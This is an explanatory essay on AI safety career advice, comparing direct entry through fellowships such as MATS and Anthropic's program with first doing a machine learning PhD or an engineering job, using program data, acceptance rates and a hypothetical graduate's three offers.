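# How the growth of AI safety fellowships changed advice on entering the field directly

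## The choice between direct entry and preparing elsewhere

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either by pursuing aims their makers did not intend or through misuse by people. Much of the work is technical. The career guide *AI safety technical research*, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on work with a large social benefit, describes technical jobs ranging from running experiments on existing models (empirical research) to reasoning mathematically about future ones (theoretical research). Other people in the field write policy, run organisations or explain the risks to the public.

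Direct entry means starting paid or funded AI safety work, or training for it inside the field, without first building a career elsewhere. Preparing elsewhere means spending a year or more on a PhD, an engineering job, government work or something similar before moving into AI safety. Advisers once told most newcomers to prepare elsewhere, usually through a PhD in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Since 2021, organisations inside the field have built up programs that train people in weeks or months, and students can now enter directly by applying to one.

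Direct entry and preparing elsewhere sometimes overlap. A PhD student whose thesis is on language model safety does safety research from her first year, and 80,000 Hours argues that with a good supervisor and topic, this work can match what she would have done in a job. Her PhD still counts here as preparing elsewhere, because she spends several years in a university before taking a job in the field.

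### A graduate with three offers

Hanna, a hypothetical student, will finish a bachelor's degree in computer science in the summer of 2027. She programs well and has two research papers, one as first author. She has offers for a machine learning PhD, a software engineering job at a large technology company, and a three-month fellowship doing AI safety research under a mentor. Few people have all three offers at once. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine learning PhD program alone probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

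The PhD would take her four to six years. Its main benefit is practice in setting and carrying out her own research agenda. The vast majority of research leads, who propose projects and direct teams, have a PhD. The software job would teach her the engineering that research contributors need to build and run experiments. It would also pay far more than a PhD stipend. 80,000 Hours cites a median of $222,000 a year for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020. The fellowship would be temporary, but she would be working on AI safety within weeks.

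Advisers compare such options partly by how much career capital they build, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that help a person do more later. 80,000 Hours defines the term similarly in *Career capital* and adds character to the list in *Our new series on building skills* (2024). Hanna's offers build different parts of it. The PhD gives her a credential that any employer recognises, but little savings. The software job gives her savings and skills that are in demand anywhere, but few contacts in AI safety. The fellowship is strong on contacts and experience of the actual work, but weak as a credential. MATS (2026), one of the best-known fellowships, tells people who mainly want a line on their résumé to reconsider applying.

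How long Hanna can usefully build career capital depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some transformative level, such as doing most AI research itself. People in the field disagree widely about them. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios ranging from general human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He also cited an argument by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic that AI research has a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2028. Hanna would then be in the second year of her PhD.

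A rough calculation shows how much depends on the date. Suppose that Hanna's work stops mattering once AI does most AI research, T years from now. If she enters directly, she does one unit of useful work a year. If she takes a five-year PhD, she does half a unit a year as a student and m units a year afterwards. The two paths come out equal when

T = 2.5 + m(T − 5), or m = (T − 2.5) / (T − 5).

With twenty years left, the PhD has to make her about 17% more productive to be worth the delay. With ten years left, it has to make her 50% more productive, and with six, three and a half times as productive. With five or fewer, no gain is large enough. The numbers are invented and the model is crude. For example, it assumes that a direct entrant finds useful work every year, which is a lot to assume of someone who has done a three-month fellowship.

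The model still helps show that the disagreement is over the value of m. Someone who thinks PhDs matter little to research ability will set m close to 1, which makes direct entry the better choice on almost any timeline. In 2024, advisers at 80,000 Hours took the other side, arguing that a few jobs account for much of the total impact and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach them. On that view, m could be well above 1.5 for some people. The advisers concluded that whether to do a machine learning PhD "doesn't depend (much) on your AI timelines".

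They gave further reasons in their guide to technical research. A person's fit for a particular PhD probably matters more than AI timelines, nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, and a student who learns that time is short can drop out. In the 2026 interview, Todd instead discussed who should bet on short timelines. A senior government official has leverage now, while a fresh graduate has little to lose by aiming at a later date, so the two can sensibly act differently even if they hold the same timelines.

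### Kinds of program

"Fellowship" is now used loosely for any program with an application form and a cohort. These programs differ in how much time they take, whether they pay, and what their organisers expect participants to do next.

A reading course is the lightest commitment. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, participants spend 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, reading about the main research problems and discussing them online in groups of about eight. The course is free, and participants can take it alongside a degree or a job. BlueDot Impact says its audience includes students and recent graduates weighing fellowships against graduate school, which is almost exactly Hanna's position. It introduces promising participants to hiring managers, but it mostly prepares people for the next program. MATS wants applicants to know the field about as well as someone who has finished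 a BlueDot Impact course.

A bootcamp teaches technical skills full-time. ARENA, held in London, lasts four to five weeks. Participants spend most of their early days working in pairs through set programming exercises. They build a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then study reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ways of testing models, and finish with a one-week project. Applicants already need to code well in Python and know some of the mathematics. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend. Its organisers say some former participants have gone on to further fellowships and others to engineering jobs.

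In a part-time research project, the participant moves from exercises to an open question. SPAR pairs people with experienced mentors for three months of remote work, typically 5 to 20 hours a week. AI Safety Camp (2025) also runs online for three months, and its teams work on projects the organisers have already chosen. Hanna could do either in the evenings while she held the software job, so she could learn a good deal about whether the work suits her without giving up any of her three offers.

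Hanna has been offered a full-time mentored fellowship, and "fellowship" from here on means a program of this kind, in which a newcomer is funded to do AI safety work under a mentor, usually for 10 weeks to 6 months. MATS is a typical case. Its *Autumn 2026* program page describes a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, with at least an hour a week with a mentor and further help from a research manager, who keeps projects moving. Fellows write a research plan midway and present their results at the end. For the summer 2026 program, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so a successful fellow may spend more than a year in the program before she needs a job.

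Other fellowships differ in format and subject. LASR Labs puts participants in teams of three or four for 13 weeks to write an academic-style paper, and its organisers look for people who hope to join a technical safety team "in the next year". In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, participants research a question in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, rather than doing programming. All of these fellowships prepare people for jobs at other organisations, but none is designed to end in a job.

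The remaining kind is the lab fellowship or residency, which an AI company runs itself and may hire from. These programs look alike, but their terms differ considerably. Anthropic pays its fellows a weekly stipend for four months of research, with its own staff as mentors. It looks for people interested in a full-time role at the company but says it does not guarantee offers. At launch, it also specified that fellows would not be its employees. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship to run from September 2026 to February 2027, offering outside researchers a stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to internal systems. It did not mention employment afterwards.

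OpenAI's older residency comes closest to a job. It began in 2022 as a six-month program for people from outside AI, and OpenAI called it a "pathway to a full-time role". Residents are salaried employees from the first day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025), they earned an annualised $210,000, and those who performed well could generally expect a permanent offer. OpenAI has since been more cautious, writing in its job posting *Residency 2026* that only "some" residents may be considered for full-time roles. The residency also covers AI research in general, so a resident who spends the six months making models more capable has directly entered the AI industry but not AI safety.

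### Possible for more people, or better for them

The claim that direct entry is now possible for more people is different from the claim that it is the better choice for someone who could also prepare elsewhere. A person can consistently accept the first and reject the second.

A graduate who wanted to do safety research without a PhD used to have to find a supervisor, money to live on and a way to show employers she could do the work. Supervisors were scarce, and 80,000 Hours blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting a job in the field. A fellowship provides a mentor, a stipend and usually a paper through one application. Formal requirements can also be low. For its latest cohorts, for example, Anthropic requires no PhD, published papers or earlier machine learning experience.

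The number of fellowship places is a poor measure of how many people can now enter the field directly. Anthropic aimed the pilot of its program at mid-career technical professionals, and MATS describes its ideal applicant as having research experience, generally at a postgraduate level. An engineer who joins a fellowship after eight years at a software company has prepared elsewhere. The fellowship helped her move into the field, perhaps a great deal, but her case doesn't show that a 22-year-old could skip those eight years. Practical limits exclude other people. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, for example, and a bootcamp without a stipend is hard on anyone who has to keep paying rent at home.

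The second claim is a comparison, and having a new option doesn't determine how it ranks against the ones Hanna already had. Her PhD would teach her just as much if MATS did not exist. To rank the offers, she needs to know whether she is likely to find a job when the fellowship ends, what employers look for, and how much difference the fellowship itself makes. This difference, called the counterfactual effect, is the gap between what happened with the program and what would have happened without it. Fellowships select strong applicants, some of whom would have entered AI safety anyway. If Hanna is one of them and the fellowship lets her enter six months sooner, those six months are its only benefit to her.

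Her answer also depends on what she wants to do. The case for a PhD is much stronger if she hopes to lead research than if she would be happy building experiments for someone else. The three offers are also less exclusive than they look, and many people are really deciding what order to do things in. If she was willing to give up the PhD place she holds now, a paper from the fellowship would strengthen a later application. A few years of software engineering would not stop her applying to a fellowship afterwards.

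An adviser speaks to many graduates at once, so advice to join a fellowship may work when few follow it but stop working as more do. Sending a thousand graduates into fellowships may not be sound, for example, if the organisations that could employ them have the staff to supervise only fifty.

Did advice to people in Hanna's position move toward direct entry after 2021, and if so, by how much? Did the fellowships cause the change? AI timelines were also shortening in these years and more organisations were hiring, and either might have changed advisers' minds without the fellowships. Did any advisers who came to favour direct entry later return to recommending a PhD or a job elsewhere, after seeing what happened to the people who followed their advice?

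## How the training programs grew and what they made possible

When volunteers ran the first AI Safety Camp in 2018, newcomers had very few organised ways to try AI safety research. The camp put people into small teams, each working on a research question, but did not provide a living income. Participants found out whether they liked the work, and those who did still had to find a supervisor and an income, usually through a PhD.

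Two programs that began in the winter of 2021–22 went further. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, ran MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, a few weeks of intensive programming for people who were good at mathematics or code but had little experience training neural networks. Redwood soon stopped running it, but ARENA built its London course on much of the same material. The other program, MATS, started with a small pilot and held its first full-scale round the following summer. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, 31 fellows worked with 7 mentors, first for five weeks online and then eight weeks in Berkeley. In its April 2022 announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, MATS offered $6,000 for finishing the training stage and another $16,000 at the end, and covered accommodation and office space. OpenAI's residency opened the same year.

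Several more programs appeared over the next two years. Student organisers in Berkeley started SPAR in 2023 for people who could only work part-time. In England, LASR Labs took on full-time teams in London, and ERA ran a research fellowship in Cambridge. Pivotal, also in London, had run seven cohorts and had 129 alumni by the spring of 2026. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where many AI safety organisations and visitors work, took its first Astra fellows in early 2024.

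Anthropic later turned its work with outside collaborators into a fellowship, having completed about a dozen such projects in the year before the launch. It planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had taken more than 200 fellows and shortened the program to four months. OpenAI's safety fellowship followed in September 2026. Both companies use Constellation's building for their fellows in Berkeley, where they may work near people on Astra.

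The table gives the terms of recent rounds for each main type of program, from bootcamps to fellowships run by the AI companies.

| Program | Length | Pay and support | Size and selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA (bootcamp) | 4–5 weeks | No stipend; travel, housing and food | – |
| SPAR (part-time research) | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | No stipend | About 300 places in a 2025 round |
| MATS, winter 2027 (fellowship) | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for most fellows | $6,400 a month, housing and meals; up to $16,000 a month for computing | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 |
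| Pivotal, summer 2026 (fellowship) | 9 weeks, then up to 6 months | Workspace in London; funding for extensions | About 25 places; about 3% of applicants accepted |
| Astra, 2026, run by Constellation (fellowship) | 5 months | $8,400 a month; up to $15,000 a month for computing | – |
| Anthropic, 2026 (lab fellowship) | 4 months | $3,850 a week; about $15,000 a month for computing | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
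| OpenAI, 2026 (lab fellowship) | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend and computing support | First round began in September 2026 |

Fellowship pay has risen at Anthropic but fluctuated at MATS. The 2022 MATS grants were $22,000 for 13 weeks, or about $1,700 a week. The stipend had fallen to $1,250 a week by summer 2026, and MATS raised it to $1,600 for winter 2027. Anthropic paid its first fellows $2,100 a week and later raised that to $3,850. At that rate a fellow would earn about $200,000 a year, not far below the median for Bay Area software engineers that 80,000 Hours cites. A MATS fellow earns much less but pays no rent. An engineer with a family could hardly have left her job for a 2018 camp, but she could now join a lab fellowship without losing much income, provided she already has the right to work in the country.

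### A fellowship step by step

Hanna's fellowship offer would have come after months of selection. MATS publishes enough about its process to follow a fellow from the first form to the last month of funding, and each step shows an obstacle that used to keep newcomers out.

Applications for the winter 2027 round of MATS opened on 18 August 2026 and closed on 6 September, with offers due in November and a start date of 19 January. Anyone who would be 18 by the start date could apply, with or without experience of AI safety. MATS advises setting aside a few hours for the general form, in which applicants name two referees, write two long answers and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. They also choose one or more of seven tracks, which range from machine learning experiments to biosecurity.

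People who pass this stage apply to particular streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. In the empirical track, applicants first take one or two standard assessments, which cover programming and research taste, meaning judgment about which experiments are worth running. The programming assessment takes three to five hours. Mentors then read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set them a task, and rank the ones they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS combines both sets of rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

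MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts for the summer 2026 round. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screen, in which a language model removed those clearly below a minimum standard. Only 804 reached the mentors. Mentors invited 519 of them to an interview or work test and ranked 189. MATS then made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The largest cut, of 1,187 people, came before any mentor had read an application. Language models scored the applicants' materials against fixed rubrics, and in the empirical track MATS combined the scores as follows:

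composite = 0.50 × r × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Here r measures how close the applicant's experience is to the streams she chose. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%).

The factor r can substantially lower a newcomer's score. Suppose MATS marks everything out of ten, and two applicants, one from safety research and one from particle physics, both score 8 for research skills. The safety researcher gets 4.0 points for this part of the composite and the physicist gets 2.4. To catch up through technical execution alone, the physicist would have to score about 4.6 points higher out of ten on that measure. MATS does not formally require AI safety experience, and physicists do get in,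 but the scoring in that round favoured people whose research was already close to the field.

#### A mentor and a research manager

Graduates without an introduction used to have to write to researchers one at a time and hope that one had time for them. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and a newcomer could reach all of those mentors through the same application. Neel Nanda, who leads one of the streams and studies the internal workings of neural networks, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

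Streams differ in how fellows get their projects. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers lead, mentors pitch ideas at an opening session. Fellows try some of them for about a week, submit their preferences, and start on an assigned project in the second week, with whoever pitched it as their main mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, the mentor and fellow choose a project together, and fellows spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. In some other streams, mentors assign the topic, so fellows get less practice in choosing a research question, which is the main thing a PhD would teach Hanna.

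Most mentors promise only about an hour a week, much as in the winter of 2022, when MATS told fellows to expect one or two hours. This is workable because research managers meet most fellows weekly, help them plan and assist with grant applications. The managers do much of what a PhD supervisor or line manager would do, so a researcher who could not take on an employee can still supervise a fellow. Pivotal and Astra also provide both a mentor and a research manager, which suggests that the arrangement works.

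#### Income and computing power

Starting in winter 2027, the main MATS program pays a stipend of $19,200 over 12 weeks. MATS also pays for travel and provides fellows from abroad with a J-1 visa, a US visa for exchange visitors. It treats the stipend as a private grant, so fellows may owe tax on it at home. Because of the visa, foreign fellows in Berkeley can't participate part-time.

Experiments on language models also cost money, and good projects can run to thousands of dollars. A student without a university account or an employer would have to pay for them herself. MATS raised its computing budget from $12,000 for the whole summer 2026 program to $8,000 a month that autumn. For winter 2027 it offers up to $16,000 a month on technical streams and $8,000 on the others. Astra and Anthropic offer budgets of the same order of magnitude. At Anthropic the money also makes up for restricted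 access, since its fellows mostly work with open models and public interfaces.

#### A paper, references and contacts

In summer 2025, all the MATS fellows presented their projects at a closing poster session, and ten also gave talks. By August 2026, MATS counted more than 215 publications from its fellows. A paper gives employers who don't know the applicant something to judge.

In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that more than 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. By the autumn, after many more fellows had taken part, it put the share who had published work at over 65%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the work got worse, because recent fellows may still be writing their papers, and producing a paper is a looser standard than publishing one. Still, a newcomer should treat a publication as likely but not certain.

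A mentor who has watched someone work for three months can also write a reference that employers in the field take seriously. The reference helps more with the next step than with getting into the program, because MATS asks for two referees when people apply. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection and found that references from people at AI safety organisations best predicted who would succeed. So an applicant who has already done an evening project with a SPAR mentor has an advantage over one who only has a professor to ask. Taking part in a lower-level program now makes it easier to get into a higher-level one.

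Contacts are harder to measure. Constellation offers Astra fellows access to more than 300 weekly visitors, and MATS houses most fellows near one another in Berkeley. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, was a fellow in the winter of 2022–23. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he says that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He says founders need to know and trust each other, and that the program let them watch one another work before committing to anything. MATS chose which alumni to quote, so such accounts show what can happen to a fellow but not how often.

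The same alumni took different routes. Cody Rushing was an undergraduate at the University of Texas when he went from MATS to research with Redwood, the clearest case of direct entry. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, went on to test GPT-4 before its release as a contractor for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later cofounded a company. Hobbhahn had already done a PhD in machine learning when he started Apollo. Johannes Treutlein still began a PhD at Berkeley after his fellowship in summer 2022, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024.

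#### The extension

Twelve weeks is short for research. Without an extension, a fellow who gets results in week ten would have to leave the project unfinished and look for a job with little to show. In 2022 MATS offered promising fellows further funding at their mentors' discretion. By the winter of 2024–25 it had a standard four-month extension, and by summer 2025 extensions lasted 6 to 12 months.

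Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get a MATS extension. About 80% of those who apply succeed, and MATS reports that around three-quarters of all fellows continue. From winter 2027, extension fellows receive $7,680 a month, with housing and computing costs covered. They can work from Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely if their mentor agrees. Pivotal extends strong projects by up to six months and accepted about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort.

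Most of the competition therefore happens at admission. Someone MATS accepts has a good chance of getting more than nine months of funded research, which is closer to a first job than to a summer school. The funding also gives them time to apply for jobs while they still have an income.

### More places and longer odds

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, even though the program had tripled in size.

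| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 5.7% |

If nearly everyone who got an offer took it, an acceptance rate of 33% for 31 fellows means that about 95 people applied in 2022. The same calculation gives about 2,300 applicants in 2025. Places grew about threefold and applicants about 24-fold, so the acceptance rate fell to roughly an eighth of what it had been.

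Excitement about AI after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 probably explains some of the rise in applications, but the programs themselves must account for some of it too. Funded places that require no PhD or earlier experience in the field attract people who would never have applied for a PhD, though many of them had little chance of getting in. In summer 2025, about 7% of applicants who completed every stage were accepted. The success of early fellows also made more people aware of the route.

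The odds of getting into MATS stopped falling in summer 2026, when it received about as many applications as the year before, had more places, and made offers to 5.7% of applicants. One year is weak evidence of a trend, and MATS may not have counted applicants in exactly the same way in both years. Pivotal puts its own acceptance rate at around 3%, and those of similar programs between 1% and 5%.

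These rates make entry look harder than it is for someone who applies widely. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programs, every program has 50 places, and nobody takes two. Each program accepts 5% of its applicants, but 250 people, or 25%, get a place. People also reapply. MATS says it routinely accepts candidates after numerous attempts, and its analysis found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because they were more likely to get past the early stages. Nobody has published how many different people apply to fellowships in a year, which someone in Hanna's position would want to know.

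Hanna's chances would be higher than 5%, because selection, though strict, favors people with a research record. MATS found that publications were the most consistent signal across cohorts, and she has two papers. A classmate with the same grades and no research would be much less likely to get in. The growth in places has changed less for him, and a bootcamp or part-time project is a more realistic way to begin.

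An applicant's field also matters. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 107 of the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track (6.4%), 17 of the 445 who chose policy and strategy (3.8%), and 6 of the 277 who chose computing infrastructure (2.2%). These rates are approximate because applicants could choose several tracks and MATS counted them in each. They still suggest that entering the field directly is easier for a graduate who can run machine learning experiments than for one who wants to write policy.

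Rejection is weak evidence that a person is unsuited to the work. MATS compared fellows' application data with their mentors' later ratings and found that the application explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in ratings, depending on the cohort. Across three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in but not who did well in the program. The comparison covers only the people MATS accepted, most of whom had scored well, so the test may still separate strong from weak among applicants as a whole. But chance decides a good deal among the several hundred people near the cutoff, and MATS's analysts likewise called selection from applications fundamentally noisy.

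Researchers in the field disagree over whether tougher competition produced better fellows. MATS's organisers say technical ability has risen. Some critics reply that fellows now know less than the early ones did about why AI might be dangerous, and that this has hurt the field. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the summer 2024 cohort to the winter 2026 cohort. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the mentors also changed, and many of the newer ones care mainly about whether a fellow can run experiments.

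MATS could add as many places as it did because it found more mentors. The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four in 2022 to 1.2 in 2026. More researchers now apply to mentor than MATS accepts. For summer 2025, 115 applied and 57 took part, and for winter 2026 MATS accepted 27% of applicants. An organisation with no manager to spare for a new employee may well have a researcher who can give a fellow an hour a week, so fellowships could grow faster than jobs.

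### A third cohort each year

Until 2026 MATS ran two rounds a year. In September it added a ten-week autumn round as part of what it called a shift to three fellowships per year. Applicants can now start in January, June or September, so a student who finishes a degree in the summer and misses the June program no longer has to wait until the following year. MATS counted 446 fellows at the start of 2026 and 631 alumni by August, before the first autumn cohort began.

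The autumn round also introduced two tracks, one on biosecurity and one for people who want to start or run organisations. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* argues that the field now has more promising ideas than general managers to take them on, and more money than it can spend. Fellows on this track spend the program launching something, with advice from people who have founded organisations. In one stream, fellows use the first week or two to decide what to build and the rest to build it. In another, run by the investment and grantmaking group Halcyon, some fellows will sort through thousands of people in the group's database and match them with organisations that need staff.

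For most of the fellowships' history, entering the field directly meant doing research. A graduate who was good at organising had to volunteer or find an employer willing to train her. The founders' track gives such people a funded way in, but some mentors want substantial experience. One asks for either a strong record of running things within AI safety or impressive experience outside it, such as five years at a top consultancy, so anyone who qualifies has already prepared elsewhere. Another, who works from BlueDot Impact's office, welcomes people from a wide range of backgrounds and asks mainly for hard work and clear communication.

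Anthropic's fellowship has also broadened, partly beyond safety. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, described a program that covered AI safety, security and machine learning in general. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to engineering students, listed five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027: two in safety and security, one in economics and policy, and two covering reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems. Fellows on the last two tracks may not be working on safety, so the total of more than 200 fellows probably overstates how many people the program has brought into the field.

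The newest programs are for people well into a career. The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, will fund up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. Applicants are expected to have a substantial body of work, and one of the three tracks is for academics and senior industry researchers who want to move into AI safety. Anthropic opened a residency in the autumn for professors, technical founders and senior ("staff-level") engineers. It lasts six weeks to six months, pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and requires no background in machine learning. Anthropic's reason is that, as models improve, research depends more and more on "the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing". Hanna could not apply to either residency for years, and would probably have to spend them doing a PhD, building a company or leading research.

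## The case for preparing elsewhere first

Advisers who favour preparing elsewhere start from the fact that residencies for senior people pay for judgment that takes years to develop, far longer than a three-month fellowship. They argue that universities and ordinary employers have more experienced mentors than AI safety does and far more places. The skills a newcomer learns there carry over if she moves into the field, they say, and her degree or job record keeps its value if she doesn't. They also argue that she will achieve enough more later to justify the wait. This last claim depends most on AI timelines.

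*The career and the community* (Ngo, 2019) made the general case for preparing outside the field first. Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety, was writing for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many of them wanted jobs at a few organisations they admired. He advised most of them to spend the first few years of their careers, and perhaps longer, building career capital elsewhere.

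80,000 Hours had recently told its readers that the most important causes lacked people with specific skills. Ngo worried that readers would focus on skills and neglect everything else. He argued that people often have influence because of whom they know and who trusts them, as well as what they can do. He was excited about CSET, a Washington think tank, largely because Jason Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how US politics worked.

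Ngo also thought that contacts outside the movement were worth more than contacts inside it. Once Hanna knows enough people in AI safety to reach everyone else there through a mutual acquaintance, each new contact in the field adds little. But she may be the only person in the field with a friend in a ministry or a chip company. A fellowship is best at providing contacts inside the field, so in Ngo's view it gives her the kind with the fastest diminishing returns.

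He wrote before most of today's programs existed, flagged the assumptions that did the most work, and asked readers to challenge them.

### Mentors and places

Ngo held that almost all the best mentorship for most skills was outside the effective altruism community. A future researcher should ideally look for a professor who cares about supervising and does it well, and a future operations manager should look for a startup run by someone who has already built several. Outside employers would also pay for training. Ngo guessed, calling the guess very uninformed, that graduates spend six months to two years in a first job before their work is worth more than their salary and supervision. If they spend that time at a software company, AI safety's few managers don't have to train them.

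*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, gives the fullest version of the argument as it applies to research. The essay mainly reflects the opinions of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. He focuses on how research leads learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, which takes practice with feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone can test only about ten in five years. A student who brings an idea to an experienced supervisor every week gets a reasoned judgment on a couple of hundred in that time.

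Professors in top departments have at least ten years of research experience, and Gleave compares them to senior team leads at the leading AI companies. Many AI safety nonprofits have younger staff and fixed research agendas. A PhD student also has funding for three to five years, enough time to try two or more risky agendas of her own.

The field has since recruited many more mentors, which weakens this part of the case. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, which comes to about 130 hours over a five-year PhD. A MATS fellow gets about 12 hours in the main program, and roughly 40 to 65 if the weekly meetings continue through an extension. The fellow gets more mentoring per week than Gleave's minimum, but the PhD student has years to act on the advice and more say over what she works on. Gleave and colleagues compared a PhD with independent research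 and with jobs carrying out other people's ideas, but not with a mentored fellowship.

There are more places outside AI safety, but the good ones are not easy to get. Hanna already has a PhD offer, but 80,000 Hours warns that someone without her publications may first need a year or two as a research assistant, and those posts can be competitive too. That would stretch a five-year plan to six or seven years. Junior office jobs may also become scarcer. Benjamin Todd told Qureshi in an interview that many organisations seemed likely to employ fewer junior workers in the short term, with somewhat more managers overseeing AI agents.

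### What carries over

Ngo assumed that the most important skills transfer. In his view, someone who has led one team can lead most others, and a PhD matters more for teaching a person to do good research than for making her an expert on its topic. If he is right, Hanna could write a thesis on a subject unrelated to safety and still become a better safety researcher.

Gleave agrees only in part. He argues that a PhD trains students very well to predict whether a project will work, but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. Students have to learn that elsewhere, for example at safety workshops or during a summer with a safety team, while a fellowship teaches it from the first week. So a thesis on an unrelated topic gives Hanna much of what a research lead needs, but she has to learn for herself which results matter for safety.

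80,000 Hours' advice to build transferable skills backfired for some readers. Its main career guide told readers to build career capital early, and one of its rankings put management consulting and technology startups at the top. In December 2017, the organisation wrote in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, that some of its most engaged readers had concentrated on consulting, software engineering and startups as a result. It now thought that these were rarely the best early choices for people who wanted to work on its top problems, and that most of those people should enter a priority career directly or perhaps go to graduate school.

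The correction depends on the difference between flexible career capital, which helps in many careers, and narrow career capital, which helps in a few. A consultant learns to analyse companies in whatever industry her firm assigns her, and almost any employer will respect the experience. But if she already knows she wants to work on AI safety, she has spent time gaining flexibility she won't use. 80,000 Hours concluded that narrow capital is usually more useful to someone focused on its top problems, and that consulting is the best choice only for people who are very unsure what to aim for. It added that jobs with immediate impact can also build good career capital.

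Preparation elsewhere therefore has to be relevant to the job Hanna wants. Software engineering was on the 2017 list of overrated choices, yet 80,000 Hours' guide to technical research recommends a software job at a large technology company or a promising startup as one of the best ways to become a strong engineer. The two pieces of advice are compatible. Research contributors mostly do engineering, so a software job gives them narrow capital. For someone who hopes to write AI policy, the same job is closer to consulting.

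Readers were slow to learn of the correction, partly because 80,000 Hours was slow to update its article on career capital. A year later it had only added a note at the top. By then it had also noticed that too many people in the effective altruism community were making the opposite error and fixating on jobs at the community's own organisations, which had few openings.

#### If AI safety does not work out

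A PhD or an engineering track record also protects Hanna if she dislikes safety research or can't get a job in it. In early 2018, 80,000 Hours consulted researchers who set a higher bar for AI safety research than it had used with some of the people it advised in 2017. It was not sure enough of the new bar to tell those people to change course. Most were in machine learning graduate programs, and it was reassured that their training would also prepare them for AI policy, engineering, or a well-paid job from which they could donate.

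The fallback would help if Hanna turns out to be a poor fit or if the field stops hiring, but it may not help if AI learns to do most AI research, because that would reduce demand for machine learning researchers and engineers everywhere. The sooner she expects that to happen, the less weight she should give the fallback.

### What the waiting costs

Ngo thought that people's work in their first few years is generally much less valuable than their later work. He was very uncertain, but wrote that someone who comes to an AI safety job after years elsewhere could plausibly be more than ten times as valuable as a new graduate in the same job. Todd made a similar estimate in 2026, saying that someone with ten years in government and real influence there might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

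If a PhD removed Hanna from the field entirely for five years, even gains like these might come too late. 80,000 Hours denies that it does, because students can do useful research and people who take jobs also spend their first couple of years learning the basics. In the model of Hanna's choice, with ten years left, the PhD would have to double her later output if she did nothing useful as a student, but raise it by only 50% if she worked at half speed. If she would also work at half speed for her first two years after entering directly, 30% is enough.

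Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, extended the argument to uncertainty about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). AGI here means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Lawsen used a forecast from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. It gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived by the question's definition. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so it would be worth it if it made a person a little more than twice as effective. Lawsen offered this as a way of thinking and told readers not to take the forecast at face value.

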